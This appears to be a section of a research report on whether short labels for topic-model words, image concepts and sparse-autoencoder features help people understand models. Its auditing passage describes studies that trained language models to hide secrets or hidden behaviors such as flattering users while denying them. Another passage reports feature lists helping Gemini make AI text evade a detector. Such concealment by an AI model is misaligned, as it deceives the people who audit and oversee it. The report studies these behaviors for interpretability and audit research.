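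The second and third topics come from the property listings and death notices in the *New York Times*, so they make sense to anyone who knows the newspaper. How people understand a list depends partly on what they know about the texts it came from. D-VAE's topics were often specialized, and people said they knew most of the words only 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two models. When Hoyle and colleagues removed answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's results improved substantially.

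Researchers now mostly score feature labels with language models, which puts the labels in a similar position to neural topic models in 2021. The history of NPMI is a reason to recheck those scores with people whenever the method that produces the features or labels changes.

### Noticing two topics in one list

A list can also be a mixture, as when "lending" and "riverside" appeared together in the invented example about the word "bank".

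Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, developed a test called topic word mixing to see whether people notice such mixtures. People see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or two. Half of the lists contain the top eight words of a single topic. The other half contain the top four words from each of two topics, chosen because they are similar. To make the task easier, half of the words in each list are in bold. In a mixed list, the bold words all come from one topic, so people only have to decide whether the two groups differ.

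The texts were articles from philosophy of science journals, and the readers were philosophy undergraduates who had studied the field. Five did the mixing test and five others did word intrusion, on topics from six kinds of model. Agreement was much lower on mixing, with a kappa of 0.27 compared with 0.69 for intrusion, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So even readers who knew the field and had a visual hint often disagreed about whether they were looking at one subject or two.

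The models also ranked differently on the two tests. Top2Vec, a method that finds topics by grouping similar documents, did worst on intrusion, where people found 69% of its intruders, but best on mixing, with a score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. BERTopic did best on intrusion, at 90%, but was among the weaker models on mixing. Prouteau and colleagues warn that the uncertainty is large, and they deliberately chose pairs of topics that were hard to tell apart. Still, a list of words that fit together well may not help people distinguish one subject from a similar one, and labels such as "legal text" fail in the same way.

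The mixing test has not yet been tried on feature labels and would need some adaptation. The labels on a list don't have to share a theme, since "past tense" and "lending" can both be true of the same sentence. Readers would have to decide whether two labels describe different aspects of one state or competing alternatives, and they may not be able to tell from the words alone.

### Predicting a model's answer from 8, 16 or 32 concepts

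The study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that labeled neurons with two photo collections also tested forward prediction. The model classified photographs by scene, such as "bedroom". Each explanation was a list of objects with weights that raised or lowered a scene's score when the objects were present. One explanation for "bedroom" used 37 concepts and began with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky.

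The 125 participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Those with concept explanations went through the following steps for each photograph:

1. Look at the photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and mark each concept as present or absent.
2. See a score for each of four scenes, which the software updates as concepts are marked.
3. Choose the scene that the model predicts.

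Another group saw no concepts. Instead, they saw ten example images that the model had assigned to each scene. Each participant saw one type of explanation, usually for ten photographs. Participants shown 32 concepts judged only five photographs, because ten took too long and overwhelmed them.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
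| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of present concepts recognized | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 56.8% ± 24.9 | – |
| Accuracy in predicting the model's answer | 64.8% ± 23.9 | 63.2% ± 26.9 | 63.6% ± 22.2 | 60.0% ± 30.2 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. Longer lists took more time and made people miss more of the objects in the photograph, without improving their predictions. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concept explanations have little or no advantage over example images. The averages support this, but the standard deviations are large. If they describe differences between participants, the 95% interval for the advantage of 8 concepts over examples runs from about −11 to +20 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit.

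All four groups did much better than the 25% expected from guessing, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped. Someone who sees a bed in a photograph can guess "bedroom" without any explanation. No group saw only the photographs, so we can't tell how much either kind of explanation added.

The researchers also calculated the accuracy figures for concepts from the concepts each person had marked, not from the person's own final answer. They added up the weights of the marked concepts and counted the scene with the highest total as the prediction, so overlooking one object could change the result. For example, the "bedroom" explanation includes weights of 4.2 for a bed, −1.3 for a sofa and 0.8 for a window, so a photograph with all three scores 3.7 for "bedroom". If an invented "living room" explanation gives 3.0 for the sofa and nothing for the other two, "bedroom" wins. But if the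 person overlooks the window, the "bedroom" score falls to 2.9 and the prediction is wrong, even if that person would have said "bedroom" without hesitation.

The choice of photographs also favored the concept explanations. The researchers used only photographs for which the explanation would give the model's answer if someone marked every concept correctly. People's errors in marking concepts therefore account for the 35 to 37 points by which accuracy fell short of 100%. On ordinary photographs, the explanation itself would sometimes give the wrong scene, adding further errors.

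The study is often useful as a warning against long lists, but its recommended limit of 32 concepts is based mainly on people's preferences. In a separate part of the study, people saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts gave the model's answer, and picked the size they liked best. The most popular choice was 16 (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%), while only 6% chose 64. People's predictions were no worse with 32 concepts than with 8, and the researchers did not test predictions with more than 32, so the results don't show that people stop being able to reason with concepts at that point.

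With the shortest list, people recognized only 72% of the concepts, which is the more relevant finding for lists of feature labels. The concepts were objects in a photograph, such as a lamp or a chair, and deciding whether a text has a "formal tone" is probably harder. Software also combined the concepts for them, whereas someone who reads five feature labels has to judge their relative importance alone. However, five labels are fewer than eight, and a reader of labels doesn't normally have to search a picture for each one.

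### Naming what the model has seen

These experiments gave people words, but *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) gave its 33 participants pictures and had them supply the words themselves. They evaluated an AI system that supposedly classified railway scenes as dangerous or not dangerous. For each decision, they saw the scene and a "concept" made up of five snippets from other images, which supposedly showed what the AI had seen in the scene. There was no real AI, and Müller put the snippets together by hand to control exactly how they differed from the scene.

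Suppose that the scene shows a person walking on the tracks. These were the five types of concept, with the average answer across all scenes to "How well has the AI done its job?" on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Type of concept | What the snippets show | Average rating | Labels that mention an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 | 55.6% |
| Generalization | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 | 36.8% |
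| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 | 35.1% |
| Wrong relation | People walking on, next to or away from tracks | 39.9 | 37.1% |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 | 30.9% |

People rated generalizations lower than precise concepts and no differently from concepts with a consistently wrong action. Müller had expected people to value generalizations. Whether someone on the tracks is walking or standing hardly matters for danger, so an AI that groups these cases seems to have picked out what matters. People were much more sensitive to errors about a person's position relative to the tracks. When the AI had classified a scene as not dangerous and people agreed, they rated concepts with these errors as low as irrelevant concepts.

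Müller suggests that participants may not have noticed what the people in the snippets were doing, or may have noticed and disapproved because they thought the AI's task was to find the most similar images. The results therefore don't establish that people can't recognize a generalization. Participants mentioned variety among the snippets in only about 4% of the explanations they gave for their ratings, but when they did, they almost always treated it as a fault. Even the precise concepts generalized to some extent, since they showed different people in different places.

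We can't use the ratings to choose between these explanations because they mix judgments of the AI's decision with judgments of the concept it showed. When the AI called a scene dangerous and showed a precise concept, people who agreed with the decision gave it 90.8 points and those who disagreed gave it 40.7. Participants could weigh the decision and the concept as they liked, so their ratings show what they penalized but not what they thought the AI had learned.

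The labels people wrote are better evidence for that. Excluding labels for irrelevant concepts, 87% to 96% mentioned the relation to the tracks, but fewer than 40% of labels for imprecise concepts mentioned an action. A typical label, "person on tracks", fits the precise concept, the generalization and the wrong action equally well, so someone who saw only the label could not tell whether the AI had detected walking, standing or both.

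Müller asked participants for a word or short phrase and suspects that they would have mentioned actions more often in longer descriptions. This analysis leaves out two participants because they labeled the scene instead of the concept. Readers of feature labels can make a similar mistake when they treat a label as a description of the text in front of them.

The study has clear limits as evidence about railway safety or real explanation methods. The participants were novices, while train drivers pay close attention to what people near the tracks are doing. No concept had the same error about position relative to the tracks in every snippet, so we don't know whether people would tell a consistent error from a mixed one. Müller suggests that adding a phrase such as "being on tracks" might help people see what varied snippets have in common. This seems likely, but it would be worth checking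 whether people then stop looking at the snippets.

### Studies with features of language models

Two recent studies let people explore SAE features directly. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool for a language model that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business and science. The tool shows snippets that activate a feature, along with the model's predictions and errors on the articles they come from, but it has no written labels. Five PhD students who already knew about SAEs used it for half an hour.

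The students often found the snippets too short to understand a feature. Pasting a snippet into the tool's test box could also give different activations, because the rest of the article was missing. When a feature was associated with many errors, they sometimes couldn't tell whether the model had misclassified the articles or the dataset contained wrong answers. Someone who saw only a label written from the same snippets would not have known about any of these doubts. Most of the students also wanted a list of every feature active on a given text, the kind of list this report considers, but the tool did not offer one.

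*ConceptViz* (2025) describes a similar tool for exploring features of large language models. Twelve computer science students tried it. In one session, a user looking for superhero features came across a related feature. The user tested it on new inputs and found that it was active for entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not for traditional heroes such as Hercules, a distinction that a reader of labels could easily miss.

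Both studies were about whether the tools are useful and easy to use. Kerrigan and colleagues interviewed their participants but had no comparison group and did not score the conclusions people reached while exploring. The students in both studies could also look at examples and try their own texts.

Two brief searches of recent preprints found no controlled study in which people saw only the top-ranked labels of a language model's features, though one may exist. If none does, nobody has measured how often people draw correct conclusions from the label lists that researchers now publish, and the best available evidence comes from studies of topic words, photographs and railway scenes.

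### An experiment with labels alone

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers would draw texts at random, not for their striking lists, and record the features active at one token of each text. They would then divide participants into four groups:

| Group | What people see | Why the group is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | Five labels | This is what a crowded display offers |
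| Labels with examples | The same labels, each with strongly and weakly activating passages | The difference from labels alone shows what the short wording leaves out |
| Random labels | Five labels from another text's list | The difference from labels alone shows whether the content of the labels matters |
| No list | Only the questions | This shows what people can guess anyway |

The random labels serve the same purpose as the random directions in the study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues. They should come from real lists so that they look as plausible as the correct ones. If people given random labels felt as confident as those given correct ones, their confidence would not depend on how the labels described the text.

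Each person would see lists made with different selection rules, such as choosing labels by raw activation, by activation above the usual level, or by effect on the output. Nobody would see the same text twice. The rule has to vary because it can determine whether a list includes the label that answers the question, as with the bank sentence.

The questions should test conclusions about the text separately from conclusions about the model. In one task, people would use the labels to choose which of four passages the model had processed. The wrong passages should be similar to the right one, such as a contract next to a patent, because a patent and a recipe are too easy to tell apart. In another task, people would see the passage along with the labels and predict the model's answer to a question about it. The sample should include enough cases in which the model gives a surprising or wrong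 answer. Otherwise people could do well by ignoring the labels and giving the sensible answer.

After each answer, people would say how confident they were and how well they felt they understood the model. Researchers could then compare each person's sense of understanding with the accuracy of their predictions.

The groups would need to be larger than in the photograph study. If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 25 percentage points, as it roughly did there, then the number of people per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ of 10 points is

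$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 625}{100} = 98$$

With 25 people per group, the same calculation gives a detectable difference of about 20 points. Ramaswamy and colleagues spent about $800 on 125 participants. At that rate, the experiment would cost around $2,500 for four groups of 98 people, or 392 in total. Asking each person more questions would reduce the spread and make smaller differences detectable, including differences between selection rules.

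## Which tasks short labels are enough for

A label can be too vague for one purpose and good enough for another. Labels are sufficient for a task if the reader's answer would stay the same after seeing the underlying examples and activations. If $A(L)$ is the answer that a reader gives from the labels, and $A(L,E)$ is the answer that the same reader gives with the examples and activations as well, then

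$$\text{sufficiency} = \Pr\big[A(L) = A(L,E)\big]$$

The invented feature labeled "legal text" was active on 40 legal passages and 10 others, and most strongly on patents. Asked whether a passage that activates the feature is legal, a reader who sees only the label will say yes. The examples would not change that answer, since four out of five are legal, so the label is enough for this question. The answer will still be wrong one time in five, with or without the examples. If the question is whether the passage is a patent or a contract, the reader needs the examples, which are mostly patents, to do better than guess.

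Tasks also differ in how much harm a misleading label can do:

| Task | What the reader has to produce | Cost of a misleading label |
|---|---|---|
| Finding where to look | A few features or texts to examine | Some wasted time |
| Forming hypotheses about data | A claim that someone can test on the texts | A failed test |
| Explaining one decision | The reason for this output | A false reason, perhaps given to the person affected |
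| Auditing | A hidden tendency of the model, if it has one | A tendency missed or imagined |
| Steering | A feature to change, and by how much | An effect nobody wanted |

The experiment proposed above would test directly whether labels are enough, by giving some people labels alone and others labels with examples. The evidence on these five tasks is less direct, because most of the readers were language models and they usually had more than the labels.

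### An index or an explanation

One view is that labels work like entries in a book's index. The entry "banks, failure of" helps people find page 212 but doesn't summarize what is on it. Similarly, someone wrote the label from other passages, so it can't describe what the feature is doing in the passage a reader is looking at. On this view, readers should always check the feature's examples and activations. Labels can then be quite inaccurate and still useful, because a bad one wastes only the time it takes to check. A ConceptViz user used a label this way when they tested a feature and found that it was active for Harry Potter but not for Hercules.

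The other view is that good labels can be a sufficient explanation by themselves. The top examples in a feature's entry can mislead, as they did for BERT's neurons, where they persuaded people of themes that held for only one kind of text. A label tested on many passages may be a better guide than ten skimmed examples. A student whose essay has been flagged by software also can't be expected to study thousands of snippets. Researchers can discard every feature whose label predicts its activation badly and build a system from the rest. A label and a number would then describe how the system decides, just as "income below the minimum" explains why a bank refused a loan.

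Both sides can accept that many current labels are poor. They disagree about how often opening the entry would still change the reader's answer once researchers remove the poor ones.

### Finding where to look

Short labels are easiest to use when a reader only needs to decide what to examine next. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses them to search attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram for a single prompt that shows estimates of how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output. To interpret one, researchers sort related features into named groups, which can take one to two hours.

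Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five activating examples and the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. GPT-5 mini then grouped the features using only these descriptions, the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens.

One test of the method used 100 questions such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model has to identify Texas before it can answer "Austin". GPT-5 mini found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 cases. It missed the features in two of the others, and in the third the graph contained none. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. But GPT-5 mini can work out from the question that the intermediate place is Texas, so it could look for labels about Texas. The result shows that labels are enough to locate a step the reader already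 expects.

A second test compared groups that people had made for 15 graphs with groups that GPT-5 mini made from the 50 most influential features. Another language model had to pick out a group's feature from ten descriptions. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for the human groups and 80.8% for GPT-5 mini's. This comparison favors GPT-5 mini, which had formed its groups from such descriptions, while people may have relied on other evidence. When the same language model had to pick out activating texts instead, the scores were almost equal (81.8% and 81.7%), and guessing would give 50%.

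The most realistic test was an open search in which Patel and colleagues used the method to annotate 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting the graphs were, and examined the top ten. They found two worth reporting. In one, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and features about rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River", which the researchers take as a sign of planning. This is possible, but "Fork" is also a word for a branch of a river, so the features may only have contributed to predicting the next word.

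Finding two interesting graphs among ten is a good result, since annotating 1,000 graphs by hand would take at least 1,000 hours and GPT-5 mini did it for about $50. The search doesn't show how many of the other 990 graphs were interesting. People also still had to open the final entries, which is consistent with the index view. On arithmetic problems, the group labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier research had found.

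A search doesn't always need labels. The tool by Kerrigan and colleagues has no labels. It ranks features by how often the model misclassifies the articles that activate them, and the students who tried it generally found these rankings helpful.

### Forming hypotheses about data

Jiang and colleagues used labeled features to study collections of text. They passed documents through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which features were active in each one. To compare two collections, they calculated the share of documents in each that activated a given feature, then listed the features with the largest differences between the two shares. They used the model only to analyze the texts, so the labels need to describe the texts correctly, but the features don't need to affect the model's output.

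The first test used two collections with known differences. One contained descriptions of movies from different genres, and the other contained a model's answers in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five labels with the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. An average of 0.75 could mean that half the matches were exact and half were only related. Some labels named the genre outright, but the label for an "organized" tone was "Q/A transition points in educational content". Someone who didn't know the answer might have concluded that the collection was about education.

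For comparisons with no known answer, Jiang and colleagues relabeled the top 200 features instead of relying on the stored labels. They had a language model summarize these features as at most ten hypotheses, then had another model check every response for each proposed property. They found that the share of responses that clarified ambiguities was 20 percentage points higher for Grok-4 than for other models. Producing the hypotheses cost between half and an eighth as much as having a language model read the texts directly. A misleading label does little harm here, because the hypothesis it suggests will probably fail the check.

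Jiang and colleagues also looked for pairs of features that unexpectedly occur together. In the Pile, for example, features for biographies often appeared with features for categories. The labels were enough to raise the question of why, but the answer came from reading the texts, which were Wikipedia articles that list their categories. The researchers expect a person using the method to read both the labels and the texts.

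### Explaining one decision

The best case for labels as explanations comes from software that detects AI-written text. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted a teacher or journal editor to be able to see why a detector had flagged a document. They used Gemini to describe each feature in at most 20 words, and then to predict from the description how strongly 50 documents would activate the feature. The label's score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the true activations. In their main filtered version, they kept only features that scored above 0.7 and trained a simple classifier on them:

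$$\text{score} = \sum_i \beta_i h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the highest activation of feature $i$ anywhere in the document and $\beta_i$ is its weight. Each feature contributes exactly $\beta_i h_i$, so a list of the largest contributions accurately describes the calculation. This avoids the problem of effects that don't add up in the classifier, but not in the language model underneath it.

The filtering reduced accuracy only slightly on texts like those used in training, where the ordinary neural detector had an F1 score of 98.0% and the most similar filtered system had 96.8%. On a test set of unfamiliar texts, another filtered version reached 92.2%, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary detector.

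These are four of the most influential features in detectors for AI-written peer reviews:

| Label, slightly shortened | Label's score | Evidence for | Human reviews activating it | AI reviews activating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "thorough" | 0.892 | AI | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Double colons after bold section headers | 0.860 | AI | 11 | 54,293 |
| "I" at the start of sentences or after punctuation | 0.866 | Human | 78,205 | 10,209 |
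| Academic review feedback or peer review decisions | 0.870 | AI | 229 | 96,612 |

The first three labels come close to what we would expect under the explanation view. Someone accused of using AI could look for "thorough" in their review and point out that thousands of human reviewers also use it. The fourth label fails badly. Taken literally, it fits almost every document in the dataset, so a reviewer who saw it would think the detector had flagged their review for being a review. But the feature was active on only 229 human reviews, so it must respond to something narrower. A reader would need the examples to find out what that is, and could not tell from the label's high score that the label was too broad.

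Dugan and colleagues also tested whether the labels predict the effect of editing a document. They gave Gemini a feature's label and had it rewrite the document to remove only that feature, then compared the change in the detector's score with the feature's calculated contribution. The rank correlations were 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews, but only 0.36 to 0.62 for more varied texts. The labels therefore worked better in a narrow field, where a phrase such as "the word see" is less likely to be misunderstood.

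In another test, Gemini received the full list of active features with their contributions and tried to make AI-written documents pass as human. After three rounds, each with a new list, 60–100% of the documents passed, compared with at most 8.7% when Gemini was only asked to make the text sound human. The labels gave Gemini information it could use.

The researchers acknowledge that their labels tend to be too broad. If a dataset contains the name "Tom" only after "Hello", a feature that activates only when both words appear may get the label "Tom" and a perfect score. In an informal check using text-matching rules, about half of the labels they examined were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Gemini did all the reading in the editing tests, so those tests don't show whether a teacher would understand the list or use it fairly.

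*Beyond the Black Box* makes a similar case for labels in monitoring AI agents. Its monitor uses SAE features to predict whether an agent needs to use a tool, although a classifier trained on the raw activations predicts better. The paper accepts the weaker predictions because people can inspect named features, but its "high" rating for audit utility is a qualitative judgment.

### A reader with no text

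In most of these studies, the reader could see the text as well as the labels. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 as a reader without showing it the text. They split GPT-OSS-20B's responses to 100 math problems into stretches of 50 tokens. For each stretch, Claude saw the ten SAE features with the highest total activation, along with those totals. Each feature's label was the five tokens on which it had been most active.

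From this, Claude had to describe in up to 80 words how the model's work progressed. Another copy of Claude wrote a description from the response itself, and five other language models rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 3.52. The raters' instructions defined 4 as weak overlap and mostly different focus.

The labels were hard to interpret, which probably explains why Claude struggled. In one example, the feature at the top of the first two lists was labeled "sides, ors, have, one, frog", and another was labeled "scrapbook, trip, qqu, shared, class". The researchers had searched 83.5 million tokens for the highest activations, so each word reflects a single extreme case. They also ranked features by total activation, which favors features that are active on almost any text.

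The paper's proposed method, which sorts the model's states into 12 groups, scored 5.74 on the same test. Each group had a readable name, such as "symbolic transformation", and a one-sentence description by GPT-5.4. Better wording probably explains part of the difference, but not all of it, because features from another kind of SAE scored only 4.09 when the researchers grouped and named them with the same procedure.

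Even the low score may overstate how much Claude learned from the SAE labels. Claude could have used the fact that the text was the solution to a math problem to guess that the model would set up the problem, calculate and then state an answer. A control group given random labels would show how many points such a guess earns.

### Auditing a model for a hidden tendency

In an audit, the reader may not know what to look for. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied an easier version of this problem in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a secret (a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender) while denying that they knew it. A small language model, acting as the auditor, then tried to guess the secret with help from various methods.

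One method gave it information about SAE features. To choose them, the researchers multiplied each feature's average activation on selected tokens by a penalty for being active too often:

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

Here $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average activation and $d_f$ is the share of tokens on which it is active in general. Suppose a grammar feature has an average activation of 10 and is active on half of all tokens, while a feature for women has an average activation of 3 and is active on one token in a thousand. Their scores are 6.9 and 20.7, so the feature for women ranks higher.

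The features consistently helped the auditor, but the auditor did better when the researchers began the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and had the model finish the sentence. The researchers also told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. For gender, it only had to choose between two answers, so a single relevant feature could be enough.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with 56 models. The researchers trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to confess it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and could talk to it freely and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

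Claude succeeded in 35.5% of audits with conversation alone. The best tool, which generated many varied text openings for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. SAE features provided little benefit for any type of model. Claude had far more than labels to work with, so the experiment measures what features add to a conversation, not what someone could learn from features alone.

Some revealing features may never have reached Claude. The features it saw came from 50 general prompts, which might not have triggered a behavior that appears only in certain situations. To remove noise, the tool also discarded any token at which the top 50 features had no common theme, but this could remove a single revealing feature among unrelated ones. The SAE came from Goodfire, and Jiang and colleagues note that Goodfire removed many harmful features from an SAE for the same model and layer. If it did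 the same to this version, some of the labels most relevant to an audit may have been missing.

Claude may also have misused good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools gave informative results when tested separately but did not help the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and say it arose because the investigator used a tool too little, couldn't distinguish signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. So a list can contain the answer and still not be enough for a particular reader.

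### Choosing a feature to steer

Steering is unusual because opening the entry may not help. Suppose a researcher wants the model to write more about cake and finds a feature labeled "cake". The examples in the entry confirm that the feature is active on texts about cake, so the researcher keeps the same choice. The label is therefore sufficient by the definition above, but raising the feature may still not make the model write more about cake. The label and the examples describe only the inputs that activate the feature, so the researcher also needs evidence of how raising it changes the output.

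In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly label quality predicts steering performance. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how accurately, on average, a language model could use a feature's label to tell which texts activate that feature.

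To measure steering, the researchers raised features for 100 concepts while the model followed ordinary instructions. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so an answer that includes the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0.

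The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the SAE with better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and disappeared in those with many active features.

The researchers then selected features by amplifying each one and measuring how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering scores were 52.5% higher on average than with the best earlier output-based method, and their correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. These results suggest using labels to find candidate features and then testing each one's effect. However, they compare whole SAEs, so they don't show that a clear label is useless for choosing between two features in the same SAE.

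Even a careful search for SAE features may not be enough to steer a model reliably. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to make GPT-OSS-20B stop and resolve ambiguities in its prompts. They searched for suitable features, combined five of them and tried different strengths, but got the behavior on only 20 of 33 prompts. Steering toward one of their own groups worked on 30.

### When the reader is a language model

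If a language model does better with labels than without them, the labels must contain useful information. But there are several reasons to doubt that a person could extract it.

A language model can read far more labels at once than a person can. Jiang's method passed 200 labels to a single summarizer, and Patel and colleagues presented features in batches of 50. People in the photograph study overlooked objects even when they had only eight concepts to check.

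The same model may both write a label and read it. GPT-5 mini described and grouped the features in the attribution graphs, and Gemini wrote, tested and used the labels in the text detector. Two copies of a model are likely to interpret a vague phrase such as "related to food" in the same way. A person may interpret it differently, and a test that uses the same model throughout would not detect the misunderstanding.

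A language model's background knowledge also differs from a person's. GPT-5 mini can name the states that a hundred cities are in without looking them up, and can recognize the syntax of many programming languages. A teacher reading the text detector's explanation may not know what "opening square bracket in list or string literals" means. When a language model also marks the answers, as GPT-5 did for Jiang's genres and tones, it may accept a connection that a person would not make.

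A person might succeed with short labels where a language model fails. The auditors in Cywiński's study were always smaller than the models they examined, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model. An experienced researcher might have noticed a revealing feature that Haiku missed. Patel and colleagues point out that people who interpret these graphs use the prompt and the surrounding features, as well as the examples for each feature. GPT-5 mini had no information about where in the text each feature was active or how the features were connected, so a person with the whole graph could have reached a better interpretation from the same labels.
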